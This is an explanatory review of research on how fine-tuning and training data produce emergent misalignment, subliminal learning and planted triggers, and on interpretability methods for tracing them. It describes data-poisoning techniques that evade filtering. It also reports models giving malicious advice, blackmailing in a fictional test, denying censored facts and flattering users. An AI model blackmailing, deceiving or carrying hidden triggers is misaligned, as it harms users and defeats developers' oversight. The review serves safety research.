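Researchers trying to make a small language model less toxic first removed the 10% of training documents with the most influence on toxic outputs, which reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. The researchers then looked for dense clusters of influential tokens and penalised the model for learning them. The penalty applied to about 2% of the tokens and reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to a billion weights.

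This supports looking for patterns within documents instead of deleting whole documents. But the larger models were trained on the same collection of text, so Matlin and colleagues say it is unclear whether the pattern would identify harmful text in other collections. It is also unclear whether this approach would beat a low-compute toxicity classifier after accounting for the computation the influence estimates require.

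## Fine-tuning experiments in which reading the data was not enough

Nobody can read all the pretraining text of a large language model, so when people fail to predict its behaviour, they may have missed the relevant documents. Fine-tuning experiments mostly rule out this explanation, because their datasets often contain only a few thousand short examples, which the researchers usually made themselves. Since 2025, several such experiments have still produced behaviour that was very hard to guess from the examples.

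### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers had not predicted this effect, called emergent misalignment, and found it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

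*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that in the original controls, neither fine-tuning on secure code nor fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching had this effect. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to cause it. A program that checked the answers for security flaws would have found them in both the harmful dataset and the teaching version.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on the teaching version still wrote insecure code about as often as the others. They also gave some misaligned answers when their instructions mentioned teaching a class on cybersecurity, while the original model gave none under the same instructions. The teaching context seems to have limited when the misalignment appeared without removing it completely.

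Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause misalignment. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. They counted a model's answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Fine-tuning on any of the datasets of wrong answers caused misalignment, while fine-tuning on the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

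The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones, which included telling someone never to see a doctor. Ranking the datasets by how alarming they looked would probably have put them in the wrong order.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on o3-mini. A score contains much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training draws on something already present in the model. They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. In some cases the feature's activity indicated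 misalignment before the model's sampled answers did.

If this explanation is right, the fine-tuning examples bring out a character the model had already learned in pretraining. Someone could read all 6,000 examples and still not know which characters the model had learned.

It is less clear how often this happens with ordinary data. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. They also found that just 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code.

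### Number sequences and subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the training examples contain no visible trace of what the model learns, whereas the examples of insecure code at least contained something bad. Researchers instruct one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune another copy, the student, on the remaining replies. The student then often names owls as its favourite animal, although it never received the instruction.

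*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with several animals, using the open model Qwen2.5-7B and 10,000 lists of numbers. Before fine-tuning, 8.9% of the model's answers to questions about its preferences mentioned wolves. After fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, up to 50.4% did in the standard setup.

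The effect mostly requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain why. The instruction to love wolves shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction $v$. Because the same activity feeds into everything the model writes, the shift also slightly changes which numbers it produces. If $g(h)$ stands for the model's number predictions when its internal activity is $h$, then for a small shift

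$$g(h + v) \approx g(h) + Jv$$

where $J$ is a table of how fast each prediction changes with each part of the activity.

The student has no instruction, but fine-tuning can give it a shift $u$ of its own. Suppose, for simplicity, that training reduces the squared difference between the two models' predictions, $\frac{1}{2}\lVert Jv - Ju \rVert^2$. If $u$ starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives

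$$u = \eta J^\top J v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u \cdot v = \eta \lVert Jv \rVert^2$$

This overlap is positive whenever the teacher's shift affects its numbers at all. Learning to predict the numbers is therefore enough to move the student partly in the direction $v$, which in this model also produces a liking for wolves.

A different model has a different $J$, and its $v$ may have nothing to do with wolves. Suppose that in model A the same internal direction makes both wolves and the digit 7 more likely, while in model B the direction for 7 has no connection with animals. A copy of A with a preference for wolves then writes slightly more 7s. Training another copy of A to write more 7s also gives it a preference for wolves, but the same training only makes B write more 7s. The real signal is spread over many numbers, but the reasoning is the same. The lists indicate a preference for wolves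 only in combination with model A.

Blank and colleagues tested this account by measuring the average shift in the teacher's activity when it was given the instruction. When they removed this shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the shift to a teacher that had no instruction, the student acquired the preference. In a second model, OLMo-3-7B, adding the model's own shift for a trait made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen teacher with the same trait, which fits the finding that traits fail to pass between different models.

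They could also predict which preferences a student would pick up. For each of 16 animals, they added the shift directly to the original model and checked how often it then named that animal. In Qwen, the correlation between this rate and the rate in students fine-tuned on numbers was 0.75. The shifts for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the original model, and no student learned those preferences. Making these predictions required the teacher's instruction and the original model, but not the lists of numbers.

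In November 2026, Long and Paulo described an experiment without a teacher model in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*. They generated lists of uniformly random numbers and estimated how much training on each number would push a model towards a chosen animal. By leaving some numbers out of the training objective, they could change the model's stated favourite animal. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between versions of one model trained with different seeds or data orders. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that training on the same list could push one model towards elephants but not another.

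The learning algorithm matters too. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that keeps each original table of weights $W_0$ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how complicated the addition can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. Nief and colleagues found that the preference for wolves was strongest at rank 32 and had almost disappeared at rank 512. Neither they nor Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found that subliminal learning failed with plain gradient descent. It needs an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, because otherwise a few very large gradients outweigh the signal.

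The instructions used during testing can also change the result. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned some Qwen students with an instruction that said they were ChatGPT. At rank 8, these students mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers under that instruction and in 0.9% under Qwen's usual one. A tester who used only the usual instruction would have concluded that training on the numbers had no effect.

### Clean examples that make a trait appear

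Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* that fine-tuning a model on a batch of data alone can fail to reveal the batch's effect when it is combined with other data. They instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. They then fine-tuned a new student on the same lists plus 100,000 that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction. This student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and in English otherwise.

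Clarke and colleagues call the examples associated with the trait poisoned and the others clean. Similar results appeared in settings that did not depend on subliminal learning:

| Trait, measured when the trigger is present | Poisoned examples only | Mixed with clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German, after training on numbers | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century, after training on archaic bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
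| Misaligned answers, after training on examples of cheating at tasks | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading other digits as 7, in an image classifier trained on mislabelled digits | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Extra training steps do not explain the German result. When the researchers trained on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture needed, the student still answered in English.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression. Suppose the model's tendency to answer in German depends on the task of continuing numbers, with weight $a$, and on the name Michael, with weight $b$. Every poisoned example contains both, so the model learns only that $a + b = 1$. They argue that regularisation, the tendency of training to favour simple or small changes, then puts most of the weight on the task. An ordinary question from Michael doesn't involve the task, so the model answers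 in English. The clean examples contain the task without the name or the German, which implies that $a = 0$. Then $b = 1$, so the name alone is enough to trigger German.

In this case, a developer who tested the two batches separately would have found nothing wrong with either. The danger depends on the contrast between them, so the developer needs to know the whole mixture.

### Traits that survive filtering

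*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hidden preference can pass between different families of models, so never training a model on text written by a copy of itself may not prevent subliminal learning. Teacher models with a favourable attitude to, for example, the United Kingdom or Catholicism wrote short, ordinary-looking answers to general questions. The researchers removed references to the favoured subject, but students fine-tuned on the remaining answers still acquired the attitude. It survived all 11 defences they tested on the data, including having another model reword every answer. Even a filter given a full description of the attack did not reliably stop it.

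In a follow-up post, *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, the researchers say they cannot identify the responsible part of the data even when they know the target. The mechanism may differ from that of subliminal learning, because answers from teachers whose activity was artificially shifted were much less effective than answers from instructed teachers.

A simpler possibility is that the filters missed something. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, raises this possibility and mentions associations such as London with rain. Rewording an answer would not remove such associations, because it keeps the content. On this view, the data did contain meaningful evidence of the attitude, but it was spread too thinly for people or filters to detect.

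This can happen even when nobody plants a trait. Developers often train one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. This practice is called distillation, and the student can inherit habits that the developers did not want. Conmy studied three such habits, using teachers and students from different model families to make subliminal learning unlikely.

Google's Gemma 3 27B often expresses distress when someone repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. Conmy fine-tuned a Qwen model on Gemma's answers to 20,000 general prompts, after removing about 1,000 in which a judging model had detected any negative emotion. The Qwen model still expressed more distress than one fine-tuned on answers from a Llama model. Removing nearly twice as many answers lowered its average distress score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a ten-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

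The second was blackmail, which Gemma 4 31B almost always resorted to in a fictional test scenario. Training a Nemotron model on Gemma's answers raised its blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 roleplay prompts made no difference, but keeping them and replacing Gemma's answers with another model's lowered the rate to 8.7%. A Qwen model trained on Gemma's answers stayed at 0–1%, so the outcome also depended on which model was trained.

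The third trait was denying facts that the Chinese government censors. After training on answers from a Qwen model, a small Llama model denied about 35% of such facts, compared with about 1% before. A filter had found only four answers about sensitive Chinese topics among the 20,000, and Conmy had removed them. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model reduced the rate to about 5%. In the second and third experiments, removing suspicious examples did little, but adding good examples on the same subjects helped a great deal. Follow-up work suggests that the Llama model may have learned the third trait from more general political content.

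*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a post from a team at Google DeepMind, suggests several explanations. A student may infer what sort of assistant would have written its training examples, and then adopt that assistant's other traits. It may also learn that it is a particular model and behave as its pretraining text describes that model. Conmy tested the second idea by removing every answer that mentioned Gemma, Google or related names. The student no longer identified itself as Gemma but was just as negative.

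A filter may have nothing to remove. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) used a teacher model that had learned to favour gambles and sometimes made up justifications for breaking rules. Student models picked up the habit of justifying rule-breaking even from dilemmas where the rules allowed either option, so no answer could break them.

### Recovering a planted trait from gradients

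*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) used the Phantom Transfer data to test whether an investigator could find a planted trait without knowing what it was. Its method, GradDiff, compares the gradients of poisoned and clean answers to the same prompt. An answer's gradient is the change in the model's weights that training on it would favour, so it depends on the model as well as the text. The two answers have much in common, such as their topic and short format, so comparing their gradients should remove most of what they share and leave the part that comes from the teacher's attitude.

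Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written news report, gives the results. The study used 4,000 poisoned answers, each paired with a clean one, and Gemma 3 12B as both teacher and student. GradDiff produced labels for internal features: British spelling for the United Kingdom, devotional language for Catholicism, US politics for Ronald Reagan and Soviet history for Stalin. It found the right theme in all four cases, but not the exact target. Four cases are too few to estimate how often it would succeed elsewhere, and a theme is easier to recognise as correct when one already knows the answer.

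Rosser and colleagues also tested how well different methods find the most important poisoned answers when the target is known. For each method, they replaced the 1% of poisoned answers it chose with clean ones and retrained the student. The student originally mentioned the target 63% of the time. The table shows the rate after retraining.

| How the answers were chosen | Rate of mentioning the target |
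|---|---|
| At random | 61% |
| By a language model that read them | 54% |
| By MAGIC, which calculates influence through the whole training run | 37% |
| By SwapMagic, the researchers' new method | 31% |

Reading the answers helped, but calculating their effect on this particular model helped much more.

The conditions were unusually favourable, because an investigator studying a trait inherited from a real teacher typically has no matching set of answers from a version of the teacher that lacks the trait. Barlark reports that the methods were expensive to run and that the researchers' first attempts in more realistic settings failed.

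### Predicting the effect of a dataset before training

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is much more predictable than its name suggests. They ran the training prompts through the original model and averaged its internal activity to find the centre of the dataset, $c$. For each of 822 test prompts, they then calculated the distance

$$d(p) = 1 - \cos(h(p), c)$$

where $h(p)$ is the original model's activity on prompt $p$. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the centre of the training data drew more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. For the original models' answers it was only −0.07.

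These figures probably overstate how well the distance predicts the answer to a single question. Li and colleagues correlated averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, and for each combination they reported the model layer with the best result. In three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room for a harmful answer. The distance also ranks questions only within one experiment and doesn't predict whether a new dataset would cause misalignment.

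They also found that format matters even when the content stays the same. Bad medical advice caused less misalignment when it was presented as computer code, for example, and changes of format lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average across the models and datasets they tested. A summary that listed only a dataset's subjects and errors would omit its format.

Developers can use persona vectors, introduced in 2025, to check a dataset for a specific trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes finding a vector by prompting the model to show a trait, prompting it to suppress the trait, and taking the difference in its internal activity. It also reports that these vectors predict how a model's personality shifts after narrow fine-tuning. To screen a dataset before fine-tuning, a developer can run its answers through the original model and measure whether they lie further along the vector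 than the model's own answers to the same prompts. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that the vectors form early in pretraining, and that vectors taken from this stage still change the behaviour of the finished model.

Findings differ on how far a single vector can be relied on. Li and colleagues compared the directions associated with misalignment in OLMo models fine-tuned on different data. The directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it *more* misaligned. Wang and colleagues, however, found the same toxic persona feature in GPT-4o models fine-tuned on code and on advice. The two studies used different models and methods, so it isn't clear whether they conflict.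 Still, a screen that has worked for bad advice may not work for insecure code.

Someone also has to choose which traits to screen for, and a developer with a list of numbers has no particular reason to screen for one involving wolves.

The successful predictions in these experiments all used the starting model. Li and colleagues ran the training prompts through it, and Blank and colleagues ran the teacher's instruction through it. Predicting what fine-tuning will do requires knowing how the starting model represents the examples, as well as their format, the rest of the data mixture and which model wrote them. For subliminal learning, it also requires knowing the fine-tuning settings, which are part of the learning algorithm, and the instructions the model will receive in use.

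A developer with access to the starting model can also fine-tune it and test the result. The training run in Conmy's experiment on negative emotion cost about $30. A trial run on the full mixture accounts for interactions that are hard to predict, but it reveals a trait only if the tests include prompts that bring it out.

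## How training examples are used to interpret a model's internals

Some of the best predictions in the fine-tuning experiments came from looking inside the model, such as at the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. A feature is a pattern in a long list of numbers, and researchers can't tell from the numbers alone that it represents a persona. They usually work out what a feature means by looking at text, so explaining a model's internals depends on data too.

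### How a feature gets its name

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the usual procedure. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and collect passages that strongly activate a feature. A language model reads a sample of these passages and writes a short description of what they share. Then a language model given only the description predicts how strongly the feature will activate on new passages, and the researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. If the correlation is low, they look for a better description.

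Suppose a feature's activation is 8 on Python code that opens a file, 6 on Python code that saves one, 0 on Python code that sorts a list, and 0 on an email about a lost file. The description "Python code" would give predictions of 8, 8, 8 and 0, which have a correlation of 0.57 with the real activations. "Python code that reads or writes files" would give 8, 8, 0 and 0, with a correlation of 0.98. Without the list-sorting code, both descriptions would give the same predictions and so get the same score. The test can show that a description is wrong only if the new passages include one for which its prediction is wrong.

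Because one language model often describes all the features, the survey warns, any systematic mistake it makes can affect every label.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers used to look for meaning in individual neurons, but many came to think that a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions in the combined activity of many neurons instead. Researchers run text through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and record its activity $h$ at one layer for each token. The autoencoder turns this activity into a longer list of feature activations $z$, and then tries to rebuild the original activity from them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives the two steps as

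$$z = \sigma(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d$$

where $\sigma$ sets most of the activations to zero. Some versions keep only a fixed number of the largest activations, and others learn a separate threshold for each feature. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction that belongs to one feature. In the simplest version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activity, and the second penalises using many features, or strong ones, at once.

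Suppose the activity for some token is just two numbers, (3, 4). An autoencoder with features in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it exactly with activations of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. If it also has a feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can rebuild the activity with a single activation of 5. The penalty is lower, so training favours the single feature.

But the autoencoder will learn that third direction only if it appears often enough in the recorded activity. If it was rare in the text the researchers used, the autoencoder may describe (3, 4) as a mixture of two other things. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) raises a related problem. In its experiments with small autoencoders trained on points around a circle, larger autoencoders used more and more features to cover the circle. An autoencoder could reduce its error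 this way while failing to learn rarer features.

The choice of text therefore matters both when researchers train the autoencoder and when they label its features. Neither text has to be the model's own training data. Researchers who have a model's weights but not its training data can still train an autoencoder on any text, but the features they find will partly reflect the text they choose.

### How the choice of text changes the result

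In an early study, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) labelled BERT's neurons using several datasets. The sentences that most activated a neuron suggested one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another, which they called an interpretability illusion. The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports that each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Some of this variation reflected differences between the datasets, since a simple classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from using BERT's activity. Some directions in the activity, however, kept a consistent meaning across datasets.

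Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every label on several datasets, and later researchers used more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its labels are less vulnerable to the illusion because the sentences behind each one come from at least two parts of the Pile. It also studied only neurons that help predict one particular next token, which probably behave more consistently than most. But it acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responded most strongly in only one kind of text.

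Features from sparse autoencoders can have the same problem. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) describes a feature in a Llama model that responded to requests for conspiracy theories among harmful prompts, and to requests to extract the subject lines from company emails among harmless ones.

What an autoencoder finds also depends on the text used to train it. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on the Alignment Forum, looks at a small Qwen chat model in which a known direction controls whether the model refuses a request. An autoencoder trained on web text from the Pile could not describe this direction with a few meaningful features. The closest feature it found was vague, and less effective than the known direction at changing the model's behaviour. A second autoencoder for the same model, trained on chats, described the direction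 better and found more useful refusal features. Someone who had used only the first autoencoder might have concluded that the model had no clear representation of refusal.

Features that work on one kind of text may fail on another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tests features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model recognises a question as answerable. These features performed inconsistently on data from other domains.

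*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an autoencoder can rebuild a model's activity well after training on relatively little text, but needs considerably more before separate training runs reliably produce the same features. Even with the same model and data, runs can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed of an autoencoder with 131,000 features, and just 30% of the features appeared in both runs.

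### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A more serious challenge came from networks with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on copies whose weights they had randomised in several ways. In many settings, the features from the randomised models were about as easy to describe as those from the trained ones, and the autoencoders reconstructed the models' activations about equally well.

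A plausible explanation is that the text has structure of its own, and a random network preserves some of it. If the word "dog" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, an autoencoder can find a feature for "dog" even if the network has learned nothing about dogs. So a label that predicts the feature's activations very well may describe the text rather than anything the network learned.

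This shows that a good score for the labels isn't enough evidence that the features are part of what the model learned, but it doesn't show that features from trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues still consider the usual scores useful, but recommend comparing them with scores from randomised networks and measuring how abstract the features are.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that features can be useful without being the model's true building blocks. Paulo and Belrose themselves suggest treating them as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Researchers can also strengthen or suppress a feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as its label implies. Strengthening the toxic persona feature did make GPT-4o misaligned. These tests give much better evidence than a description of the texts that activate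 a feature, but researchers have to run them for each feature separately.

Neither kind of test shows how the model came to have the feature. Several methods published in 2026 address this question by applying training data attribution to the model's internals.

### Which examples built a circuit

Many language models have induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and now mentions "Harry" again, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely to come next. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the training examples that cause these heads to form. They used the influence formula, but replaced the model's output with a score for how well a head performs its function, and considered only that head's weights.

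To test the estimates, the researchers retrained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million weights, over the part of training in which the heads appear. They kept the random seed and data order the same. In some runs they prevented the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, from changing the weights, and in others they added extra copies of them. The heads formed more slowly without these examples and faster with the copies. Removing or adding the same number of random examples made almost no difference.

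Much of the influential text was highly repetitive, including LaTeX, XML, database rows and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg" over and over. This makes sense because a model can predict such text well by copying what came before. Someone cleaning the training data by hand might have deleted some of it as junk.

The heads eventually became about equally strong with or without the influential examples, although Chen and colleagues call those examples necessary. Heads continued to develop even when 95% of the examples in part of this period had no effect on the weights. The influential examples therefore changed how quickly the heads formed but were not required for them to form. Chen and colleagues also describe the heads as a "collective property" of the training data. This finding resembles the one for the image generators in which no single source made a noticeable difference.

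The patterns that helped one model also helped the others. The researchers took the 2,000 most influential examples for the smallest model, had a language model describe their structure, and generated new text with the same structure. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10% to 16%. The largest model's score rose by 9.8%, compared with 2.6% when the text was based on that model's own influential examples.

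The models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text strengthened and weakened along with their induction heads. Chen and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the heads support the ability, but accept that something else might explain the link, such as repetitive training text improving both separately. They also calculated influences for OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights but did not retrain them, so the causal evidence comes only from very small models.

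### Influence on a concept

Researchers may not know which attention heads to study for a trait like malice. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how training examples influence a direction in the model's activity that represents the trait. This direction can be a persona vector or come from a sparse autoencoder.

This avoids a problem with starting from a single answer, much of which may be unrelated to the trait. In one test, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, but also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions identified training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Measuring influence on an "evil" direction instead identified examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. These topic labels came from an autoencoder for Gemma 3, but the fine-tuned model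 was a Qwen model, so the labels describe the training text and not that model's internals.

Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on datasets that cause emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned two models on four mixtures of good and bad examples, removed the examples that a method ranked highest, and retrained. This substantially reduced malice in every setting, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the most influential 10–20% of a dataset could make a model more malicious than training on all of it. With insecure code, for example, the "evil" score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the whole mixture, but roughly ten times as high after training on the most influential examples.

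The method is no faster than ordinary influence functions. The speed gain of about 20 times belongs to a much simpler approximation, as the times for 1,000 training examples show:

| Method | What it calculates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Influence on an answer | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | Influence on a direction $v$ | 1,170 s |
| Projection difference | $v^\top [a(x, y) - a(x, y')]$ | 142 s |
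| Vector filter | $v^\top a(x, y)$ | 57 s |

Here $a(x, y)$ is the model's activity on a training prompt $x$ with answer $y$, and $y'$ is the answer the model would have given before fine-tuning. Leaving out the Hessian and assuming that all examples affect the weights in the same way reduces Concept Influence to roughly the projection difference, the same check developers use to screen data with persona vectors. The vector filter also leaves out the model's own answer $y'$, so it can give a high score to an example that teaches the model nothing new.

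The two approximations worked well when the training examples resembled the trait, as with bad medical advice. They were less reliable on mathematical mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum presumably doesn't register as malicious in the original model, even if training on many wrong sums makes it more malicious.

The vector filter did best on a more ordinary dataset, about 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all the English ones raised a Qwen model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its harmfulness score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and a harmfulness score of 0.8. Harmfulness rose with the amount of data, so the lower harmfulness score may come partly from using less of it.

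### A simple model of refusals

Habibi and colleagues trace training examples to a set of rules instead of a single feature. They took 75 autoencoder features that differed between harmful and harmless prompts and used them to predict how likely a Llama model with 3 billion weights was to begin its answer with "I can't". If $X$ holds the features' activations on each prompt and $Y$ the logarithms of the refusal probabilities, the weights of the features are

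$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Researchers took one training step on each of 200 possible fine-tuning examples and measured how the step changed the model's internal activity ($X$) and its tendency to refuse ($Y$). They could then calculate how each example changed the weight of each feature, and whether it did so by changing $X$ or $Y$.

Some weights revealed gaps in the original model's behaviour. A feature for requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups predicted compliance, because the model refused only 32% of the prompts that activated it most, compared with 42.9% overall. Training examples also had side effects. Teaching the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog made violent requests count more towards refusal, as expected, but it also made requests about copyright count less.

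The researchers then looked for examples that mainly affected the wrong features, reviewed them by hand and fine-tuned the model without them. Its accuracy on 200 test prompts was 84.0%, compared with 79.5% after fine-tuning on all the examples and 80.0% after removing examples by an automatic rule. The 4.5-point gain over using all the examples amounts to nine prompts in a single run, and the researchers did not compare it with removing the same number of random examples. The original model had scored 85.0% but refused fewer of the harmful prompts.

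The set of rules also approximates the model poorly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it correctly predicted whether the model would refuse 69.6% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 68.0% of the time. An example's effect on the rules' weights may therefore differ a good deal from its effect on the model.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

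In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used autoencoder features to analyze a dataset before training on it. The dataset, Dolci, is a public collection of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Training on such pairs makes the preferred answers more likely. The researchers ran both answers through a sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B, grouped related features, and calculated which groups were more active in the preferred answers.

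The researchers then trained the model and compared its answers before and after training. The differences in the data accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). For effects limited to certain kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%, probably because many of those prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The features also pointed to specific problems. Some preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, and the trained model did worse on safety tests. Others flattered people who asked about speculative physics, or added links to answers on sensitive subjects, and the trained model did both more often. Most of the links were invented. Researchers didn't need to know in advance what to search for, a requirement that had seriously limited the word counts and trait screens in earlier studies.

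These results are the best evidence so far that people can predict a dataset's effects by examining it, provided they do so through the model's features. They don't conflict with the results on subliminal learning, because here the preferred and rejected answers differed in ways that a feature could detect. However, the researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so the 90% figure may not hold for other prompts. The method also uses the features mainly to classify text, and the test doesn't show that the model uses them to produce its answers.

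Preventing the model from learning an unwanted behaviour was harder than predicting it. One approach subtracts a feature's score $s$ from the reward:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda s(x, y)$$

This was the most reliable way to restore refusals of harmful requests in models with 7 to 70 billion weights. But attempts to reduce one stylistic habit, such as bold text, usually reduced others, such as emojis and tables. Of four narrower behaviours, including the flattery about physics, only invented links fell by a statistically significant amount. Bhalla and colleagues think the other behaviours were too closely connected to things the model learned elsewhere.

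### Whether attribution to data ignores the model

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* objects that training data attribution methods attribute a behaviour entirely to the training data, "completely ignoring internal computations". This is true of text searches such as OLMoTrace, which would return the same documents for the same answer whichever model wrote it. The objection is less fair to influence functions, which depend on the model's gradients. But an influence function still produces a list of examples and doesn't explain the steps between input and output, which seems to be the survey's main point.

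The survey has a chapter on these methods because researchers increasingly combine them with analysis of the training data. They study a model's internals to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then check it against the data.

Chen and colleagues also criticize most work on models' internals for neglecting where a mechanism came from. The history of feature labels shows that researchers often can't say what a feature means without examples of text. They could identify the Clock and Pizza procedures without such examples, using the mathematics of addition and the networks' activity. But no such formula exists for features like refusal or malice, so researchers need examples to name them.

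Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, attribute the division more to separate research communities than to differences between the methods. Researchers remove a training example and retrain, switch off a neuron, or hide part of an input, then measure how the output changes. All three communities also use gradients and simple linear approximations to avoid doing this for every example, neuron or pixel. The shared mathematics makes the methods easier to combine, as Concept Influence does, but their results aren't interchangeable. Switching off an induction head shows what it contributes to the trained model's output, while removing repetitive text from the training data shows that the head would have formed more slowly without that text.

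## Blind audits with and without the training data

Researchers who study a model's internals often know which trait they are looking for, but an auditor usually doesn't. In a blind audit, one group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another group tries to find the fault without being told how the model was made. If auditors get different kinds of access, the results also give some idea of what an auditor needs to find the fault.

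### Anthropic's auditing game

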